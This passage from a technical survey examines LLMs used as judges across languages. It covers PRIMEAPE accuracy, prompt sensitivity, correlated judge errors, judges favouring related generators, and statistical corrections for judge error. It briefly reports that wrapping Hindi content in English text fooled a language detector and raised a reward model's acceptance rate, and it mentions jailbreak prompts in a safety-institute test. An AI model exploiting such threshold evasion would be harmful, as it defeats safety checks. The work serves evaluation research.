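| GPT-4o-mini | 46.6% | 34.8 |
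| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 21.5 |
| Majority label | 66.0% | 28.3 |
| Always "tie" | 47.7% | 21.3 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the majority-label baseline on accuracy, but nine of the twelve judges beat it on macro-F1. Most judges can distinguish better responses from worse ones to some degree, but they choose "tie" far less often than people do.

High accuracy on safety is thus weak evidence of skill. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest that first used the English pairs. The winning system, built on a model with only one billion parameters, reached 94% accuracy on safety. Since 96% of the English safety labels are ties, it could have reached that score by almost always answering that both responses were good.

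Macro-F1 scores aren't comparable across languages when one language is missing a label. A judge that always answers "tie" gets 32.6 for safety in English but 49.8 in French, because the French annotators never used one of the three labels, so the average covers two labels instead of three. Only one of the 103 French safety labels is not a tie, and that pair determines half of a judge's score. The same is true of Spanish safety, and in Urdu half the score depends on two pairs.

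### Failures by language and criterion

Averages over criteria or languages hide some severe failures. In the table, a verdict is readable if a program could extract it from the judge's answer. Unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

| Language | Pairs | Ties on naturalness | Macro-F1, twelve judges | Macro-F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Readable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 46.5% | 32.2 | 42.5 | 86.1% |
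| French | 103 | 95.1% | 35.6 | 41.6 | 99.2% |
| Hindi | 200 | 2.5% | 52.0 | 65.5 | 92.3% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 24.7% | 35.1 | 44.4 | 92.0% |
| Spanish | 86 | 12.8% | 37.4 | 48.1 | 96.8% |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.0% | 44.3 | 54.2 | 93.9% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 15.5% | 31.4 | 49.7 | 73.3% |

The judges fail most clearly on safety in Yoruba, where only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the baseline. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were right on 6% of pairs, because they almost always chose A or B where people saw a tie. GPT-4o-mini has the same problem in English, with a macro-F1 of 10.7 on safety, but the two Llama models do not. Llama 3.3 70B scores 38.7 on English safety, above the baseline, and 8.5 on Yoruba safety. Its average over the five criteria is almost the same in both languages, 38.2 in English and 37.1 in Yoruba, so the failure doesn't show in the average.

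Small judges often failed to give a readable Yoruba verdict. Only 1.9% of Phi-4-mini's verdicts and 12.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were readable. The instructions were in Yoruba too, so these judges may have misunderstood the task rather than the responses. Running them with English instructions would help to show which they misunderstood.

The scores are a poor guide to how well a judge knows a language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher in Yoruba than in English, but surely not because it reads Yoruba better. The English responses come mostly from older models, and annotators differed in how they used ties. On naturalness, ties make up 95.1% of the French labels but 12.8% of the Spanish ones, although the same five models answered the same instructions. These models are unlikely to be equally natural in French yet differ widely in Spanish. With 15 annotators for seven languages, the habits of one or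 two people could account for much of the difference.

The rejected pairs support the same conclusion. Annotators rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish pairs and 97 of the French ones, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba. These uneven rejections don't explain why the judges did best in Hindi, because on 62 comparisons that annotators kept in all six non-English languages, the judges' average was still highest in Hindi (52.7) and lowest in Yoruba (34.2).

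Length may explain part of the high Hindi scores. A program that always chose the longer response would match about 86% of the Hindi annotators' labels on overall quality. Judges chose the longer response 7 to 9 percentage points more often than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly less often in Hindi. A judge's preference for longer responses therefore raises its score in Hindi and lowers it in Norwegian. Reporting the program's score alongside the judge's would show how much of the judge's agreement could come from length alone.

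### The prompt changes the ranking

Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts in each language, with different wording and answer formats. They ranked the judges under each prompt for every combination of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations, and the average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.59.

In English, Phi-4-mini ranked second of the twelve judges by average macro-F1 with the first prompt (38.4), eleventh with the second (17.5) and ninth with the third (29.9). Much of the drop from the first prompt to the second reflects its trouble with the answer format, as its share of readable verdicts fell from 99.0% to 52.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all languages changed by less than a point across the three prompts.

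The researchers used the second prompt for the main English results. They chose each language's prompt by a vote across judges and criteria. Each judge's vote went to the prompt on which it scored best, counting only readable verdicts. Unreadable verdicts therefore didn't count against a prompt in the vote, but they did count against the judges in the results. The vote also used the test data, which may make the published scores slightly too high.

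The order of the responses had less effect on the overall scores. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. The judges tended to favour whichever response came first, so showing A first could have inflated their agreement with the annotators. But swapping the responses lowered average macro-F1 only from 38.3 to 37.5. The judges' preference for the first response was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French, so it did not simply grow as training text became scarcer.

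### Shared errors and majority votes

The five judges with the highest macro-F1 agree with each other (average Cohen's kappa 0.46) more than with the human labels (0.28). When one of them is wrong about a pair, another is wrong about the same pair 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five give the same verdict and the human label differs. In more than half of those cases, the judges prefer one response and the annotator marked a tie.

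Mistaken human labels could produce the same pattern. If an annotator marks the wrong response, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. PRIMEAPE has only one annotator per pair, so it can't show how often this happened.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, largely avoids this problem by using the majority verdict of 100 people per item as the reference label. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The loss of information is easier to see as an effective number of independent judges:

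$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

With n = 9 judges and an average error correlation ρ̄ of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

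More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 91% to 93% of English RewardBench pairs correctly, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, which make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges make few real ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the first three judges, so the effective number doesn't predict a vote's accuracy.

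Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is, for example when ten judges each vote on 100 pairs and a test treats the 1,000 votes as independent. In up to 28% of comparisons in the same study, such a test found a significant difference but a test with one observation per pair did not.

On PRIMEAPE, the majority vote of the top five judges has a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.4. Votes by nine and by all twelve judges do worse, at 46.5 and 45.7. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that no jury taking the median of several scores clearly beat the best single judge on any of its panels. On 82 of the 83 items where a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer.

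As in Fu and Liu's 25-language study, voting still helps when nobody knows which judge is best. The top five judges average 46.4, so their vote scores 2.5 points higher on average than one of them picked at random, and it beats four of the five.

Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.29. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had a kappa of 0.64.

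### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

A judge's written rationale can support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. In one PRIMEAPE pair, two responses list the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A for its richer and more detailed overview. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because it kept to features that set one tool apart from its competitors, while A mixed these with general benefits of online software. Each rationale supports its verdict, but the annotator and Gemini used different standards for a good answer, and checking the rationales for coherence can't show which standard is right.

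To measure this on a larger scale, Mikhailov and colleagues used a small natural language inference model to identify which verdict each rationale supported. When a judge's verdict contradicted the human label, its rationale supported the judge's own verdict about 66% of the time and the human label about 18%. The second figure is bound to be low, since a rationale can support at most one verdict.

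The pattern was even stronger with human readers. They read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the instruction or the responses, and said which verdict each one supported. They identified the judge's verdict from 84.7% of the rationales when the verdict was right and 86.6% when it was wrong. A coherent rationale is therefore almost no evidence that the verdict is correct.

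Comparing the judge's reasons with the annotator's is more informative. By the inference model's estimate, rationales for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning, while those for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. But this comparison requires written human reasons for the same pair, and a judge may give good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

The method also failed in Yoruba. The inference model recovered the human label from only 56% of the Yoruba annotators' own rationales, compared with 81% to 88% in the other languages. It labeled all 13 rationales that said response B was best in every respect as supporting A, so the researchers left Yoruba out of this analysis. Without this check on human rationales, they could have mistaken the inference model's errors for incoherent reasoning by the judges.

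Asking for a rationale before the verdict did not reliably improve the verdict. When judges assessed all five criteria in one answer, macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points on average. Most of the gain came from three small judges that gave more readable verdicts, and six of the other nine did worse. When judges assessed each criterion separately, asking for rationales lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points.

### Do judges favour related generators in every language?

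PRIMEAPE includes twelve combinations of a judge and a generator from the same family, two of which are the same model. The researchers first calculated how much more often a judge preferred the generator's responses than people did. They then subtracted the same excess for six control judges from other families:

$$B_{jg} = \bigl(s_j(g) - s_h(g)\bigr) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k}\bigl(s_k(g) - s_h(g)\bigr)$$

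Here s_j(g) is how often judge j prefers generator g's responses, s_h(g) is how often people do, and k runs over the control judges. Suppose the related judge prefers a generator 62% of the time, the controls 55% and people 50%. The excesses over the human rate are 12 and 5 points, so the measure is 7 points. If people preferred the generator 60% of the time, the excesses would be 2 and −5 points, and the measure would still be 7.

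When all judges assess the same pairs, the human labels cancel out, leaving the same comparison between judges as in the four-family panel. Like that comparison, the measure can't show whether the related judge or the controls are wrong. The related judge may be closer to people than the controls are, and publishing the two excesses separately would reveal this.

The table gives the averages over the five criteria in percentage points. Each judge has one related generator in English and a different one in the other six languages.

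| Judge | Generator in English | English | Generator in the other languages | Other six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | GPT-4o-mini (same model) | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | Llama 3.3 70B (same model) | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | +6.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 |
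| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | +5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 |

Nine of the twelve values are positive, from 5.2 to 11.0 points, with confidence intervals entirely above zero. The other three don't follow a simple rule. GPT-4o-mini favours its own responses but not GPT-4's, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavours its own. Llama 3.1 70B's value of −1.3 is compatible with zero.

Unreliable control judges could account for part of the positive values. Two of the six controls, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, were among the three weakest judges in the study. If a generator deserves to win 70% of its comparisons, and the related judge and four controls pick it at that rate while the other two controls choose at random, the controls average 63%. The related judge then appears to have a preference of almost 7 points although it is fair. For a weak generator, the error would go the other way. This can't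 explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini have opposite values for the same GPT-4 responses, but it makes the sizes of the values uncertain. Repeating the calculation with only the four stronger controls would be a simple check.

Averaged over the six judges, the preference is 4.5 points in English and 4.0 points in the other languages. These averages don't show that language has no effect, because the generators also differ between English and the other languages. It is also unclear which models wrote the English responses. Mikhailov and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the 2026 paper lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The families are the same in both lists, so the signs may still be meaningful, but a comparison between particular models depends on which list is right.

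The published results also combine the six non-English languages, and Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba make up 62% of those pairs. The results show that judges can prefer related generators outside English, but not in which languages. A preference in Hindi and none in Yoruba could produce the same average as equal preferences in both.

Because the data are public, other researchers could calculate a value for each language. In Yoruba, each generator appears in 80 comparisons, all based on the same 20 instructions. Judging by the published intervals, the margin of error would be roughly 3 to 6 points. That might be precise enough to detect a preference as large as GPT-4o-mini's for its own responses, but probably not to tell whether a 5-point preference is larger in Yoruba than in Hindi.

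## Checking a judge in each language: published practice and score correction

PRIMEAPE has human labels in all seven of its languages, but researchers often use a judge in a language without comparing its verdicts with anyone else's. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* measures how common this is. The researchers searched titles and abstracts in a November 2025 copy of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of the 650 papers that mentioned LLMs as judges or evaluators, only 49 also contained a word such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". In 33 of those 49, an LLM graded text, mostly the output of other models.

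### What the survey found

The survey's notes on each paper give these totals:

| How the researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or other reference labels, in every language they used it in | 15 |
| Against people, in some of the languages | 3 |
| Against people, in English only | 2 |
| Against people, without saying in which languages | 3 |
| Only for agreement with itself, as in Fu and Liu's 25-language study | 3 |
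| Not at all | 7 |

Only two papers validated the judge in English alone, so these totals don't support the survey's conclusion that researchers still mostly do this. Papers with at least one low-resource language checked the judge in every language more often (10 of 19) than the other papers (5 of 14).

Ten of the 33 papers never compared the judge with human judgments or other reference labels. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people in English. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on its multilingual abilities. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models score answers in Yoruba, and no human checked the scores.

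A paper also counts as validated if the researchers measured agreement and found almost none, so the 23 papers with a human or other reference check include some whose judges did badly. Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on summaries in some of their 37 languages. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for spotting assumptions about gender, but only 0.03 for summary quality. Rolshoven and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.26 between DeepSeek-V3 and lawyers.

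Twelve papers used a single model as judge, and three more used several models from one family. The other 18 used judges from at least two families. GPT models were judges in 26 papers and the only judges in ten of those.

The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Apart from a few opening questions about the LLM's role, it has eleven questions, which in short form are:

- Would a metric without an LLM work as well or better, and did you use one alongside the judge?
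- What are the real-world risks of using a judge in this field?
- Did you report results for several judges or for an ensemble?
- In which languages did you use the judge, and how well-resourced are they?
- Did you check the judge's performance in each language, and say where you did not?
- Did you check the judge model's general ability in each language?
- Did you give statistical confidence estimates for each language?
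- Did people evaluate at least some of the texts in each language?
- Did you allow for disagreement and bias among these people?
- Did you document how you chose them, their language skills, their expertise, and matters such as pay and conflicts of interest?
- Did you consider cultural bias and other aspects of representativeness besides language?

The checklist has no item for how often the judge accepts bad text or rejects good text. Readers need both error rates to correct a published score.

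### Early checks with native speakers

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with native speakers in nine languages. The speakers rated about 7,300 texts from a writing application for fluency, content, task completion, offensive material and invented facts. Three people rated each text, and the researchers compared GPT-4's scores with the majority. These are the results for five of the languages:

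| Language | Agreement among the three people | GPT-4's agreement with their majority |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 97% |
| German | 93% | 93% |
| Chinese | 89% | 83% |
| Czech | 89% | 82% |
| Japanese | 91% | 78% |

GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did. High agreement with people is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges well here, because most texts got the same rating on each criterion, so a judge that always gave that rating could often match them. The application also ran on GPT-4, so the high scores may partly reflect self-preference.

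The study found that GPT-4 rated text too highly and that its ratings agreed least with human ratings in Japanese, Czech and Chinese. The survey cites this as evidence that judges overrate text most in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts, but none of the nine languages is low-resource by the survey's own definition, and Japanese and Chinese are among the languages with the most data. The results therefore don't show how GPT-4 would rate text in a low-resource language such as Yoruba.

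In *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers rated summaries in ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili. GPT-4 agreed with them most closely and GPT-3.5 did poorly. According to the survey, agreement was worse in low-resource languages such as Bengali. The judges' reasons often differed from the speakers' reasons. All of these judges date from 2023 or earlier, so the agreement rates are out of date.

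### A joint test by government institutes

In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced a joint test in several languages, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules). A third model, from a different family, judged whether each response was acceptable. Annotators from the participating institutes then labelled the responses in ten languages.

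| Language | Responses on which the judge and people differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and had a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

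The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the ranking, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Different institutes labelled different languages, usually with few annotators, so some of the variation may come from how strict the annotators were. The prompts also differed. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks. The Cantonese annotators also applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so a request meant to test copyright violations was harmless.

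A disagreement rate also combines two opposite errors. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 Telugu responses and the judge disagrees with them on 15. If all 15 are bad responses that the judge accepted, it reports a pass rate of 95% and catches only five of the 20 bad responses. If all 15 are good responses that it rejected, it reports 65% and catches all 20. The disagreement rate is 15% either way, but the first judge makes the model look much safer than it is and the second makes it look much worse.

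### Correcting a score

Sensitivity is the share of good responses that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects. To estimate them, researchers have people label a sample of responses and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With θ as the true pass rate, p as the rate the judge reports, q₁ as sensitivity and q₀ as specificity:

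$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

The formula on the left adds up the good responses that the judge accepts and the bad ones that it wrongly accepts. Solving it for θ gives the correction. Suppose a model does equally well in two languages, but the judge reads Language A much better than Language B:

| Per 100 responses | Language A | Language B |
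|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 80 | 80 |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| Good responses accepted | 76 | 60 |
| Bad responses accepted | 2 | 6 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 78% | 66% |

The judge's errors produce the whole 12-point gap. The correction gives (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80 for Language A and (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.80 for Language B.

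Researchers need to measure the judge's error rates in Language B itself. If they used the rates from Language A, the corrected score for Language B would be (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.66, which is almost identical to the uncorrected score and still 14 points too low.

The direction of the error depends on how good the model is. If only 20% of its responses were good in both languages, the judge would rate 27% as good in Language A and 39% in Language B. The model would then look 12 points better in the language where the judge is less accurate. This may be one reason judges often overestimate systems in low-resource languages, where many responses are bad. A weak judge also understates improvements. A real improvement of 10 points would show up as 8.5 points in Language A and 4.5 in Language B.

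### How many human labels it takes

The corrected score is uncertain because the researchers judge a limited number of responses and estimate the error rates from a sample. Lee and colleagues include both sources in the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right)$$

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has assessed, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of responses that people labelled good and bad. The fraction in front makes the uncertainty grow quickly as the judge gets worse. It is 1.4 for Language A and 4.9 for Language B.

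Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a version called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Ȳ is the share of labelled responses that people accept. The two p̂ values are the judge's pass rates on the remaining responses and on the labelled ones, and λ is the judge's weight. Suppose in Language B people accept 82% of the labelled responses, while the judge accepts 69% of those and 66% of the rest. The labelled sample seems slightly better than the rest, so the method lowers the 82% a little. Fiedler's approximation for the best λ gives 0.32, so the estimate is 0.82 + 0.32 × (0.66 − 0.69) = 0.81. In Language A, where the judge is better, λ would be 0.79.

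The next table compares the methods when a judge assesses 1,000 responses and people label another 200 chosen at random. It shows the expected estimates with their 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 78% ± 2.6 | 66% ± 2.9 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 80% ± 5.5 | 80% ± 5.5 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 80% ± 4.9 | 80% ± 15.0 |
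| PPI++ | 80% ± 3.8 | 80% ± 5.2 |

The raw score in Language B is wrong, despite its narrow margin of error. The correction removes the error but makes the estimate so uncertain that the researchers would get a better one from the 200 labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the labels alone because it gives a weak judge little weight. But it can't save much human labeling in Language B, where labels are hardest to get.

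Lee and colleagues worked out when the sensitivity and specificity correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even when the judge can assess unlimited responses. At a true pass rate of 80%, the minimum is about 89%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. People often disagree about such answers, which limits how well any judge can match their votes. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval.

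### Error rates change with the generator

PPI++ needs labels for the same model that the judge is grading. Suppose the judge reports a 66% pass rate for a new model whose true rate is 80%, and researchers reuse old Language B labels from a model with a true rate of 60%, for which the judge reported 57%. With λ = 1, as in the original prediction-powered inference, the estimate for the new model is 0.60 + (0.66 − 0.57) = 0.69. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 80%, so it is attractive to label one sample and reuse it for every model.

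This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses. Family preference is one reason why it might not. Fiedler tested the assumption with answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| | Maths: Mistral Large | Maths: Gemma 4 | Biology: Mistral Large | Biology: Gemma 4 |
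|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better, but both judges' raw scores put Qwen well ahead. Sharing the error rates made this error worse, and the confidence intervals excluded the true lead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true value.

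The problem is visible in Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When judging biology answers, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. A judge's preference for its own model family can't fully explain this gap, because Mistral Large belongs to neither model's family.

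Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models. A clear difference means the models can't share a correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that they can. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen.

If a judge's error rates vary with both language and generator, each combination of the two needs its own labels. At 200 labels per combination, comparing five models in ten languages requires 10,000.

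Using separate settings for each language also requires knowing which language a text is in. Zhou, Resck and colleagues gave a reward model separate thresholds for English and Hindi, so it accepted half of the safety items in each language. They then wrapped Hindi content in English text. A language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75% under the lower English threshold. Correcting scores by language could fail on mixed text for the same reason.

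### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Where people disagree, a judge can't match everyone, so it is fairer to compare how well the judge matches people with how well one person matches the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

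The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the remaining annotators. A statistical test then determines whether the LLM does at least as well as the person, after an allowance, ε, for how much cheaper the LLM is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

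Suppose one annotator agrees with the others better than the LLM does on 20 of 100 items, the LLM agrees better on 15, and they tie on 65. The annotator leads by 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the LLM passes (p = 0.007), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.20). A pass therefore means little unless the researchers state the allowance. The LLM may pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace, and the test is most lenient when those people are experts.

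Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, five of the six passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on MT-Bench, the source of the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time.

Many datasets don't suit this test, because different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) needs only three labels per item, and the labelers can differ from item to item. It replaces one of the three labels with the LLM's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the loss may be at most 10% of the disagreement among people. If human agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, the disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56. *AltRA-Test* repeats the comparison on 300 resampled versions of the data, and the LLM passes if it stays within the limit in at least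 95% of them.

The researchers tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a step-by-step prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). When each LLM used the best of up to five prompting methods, the figure rose to 47.3%. This higher figure is probably too optimistic, because trying several prompts on the same data gives an LLM several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

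Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset of labelled photographs, because the right answers are known. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But when people hardly agree with each other, even random labels can pass, because replacing one person's label makes little difference. The researchers therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

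A pass doesn't show that the judge treats every generator equally, since the test doesn't compare errors between generators. A judge could also pass on a mostly English dataset and still be unreliable in Yoruba. In a simulation of a similar case, with a large and a small group of annotators who held different views, an LLM that followed the large group usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, which for languages means three labels per item in every language. MENLO has that many, but PRIMEAPE has only one.
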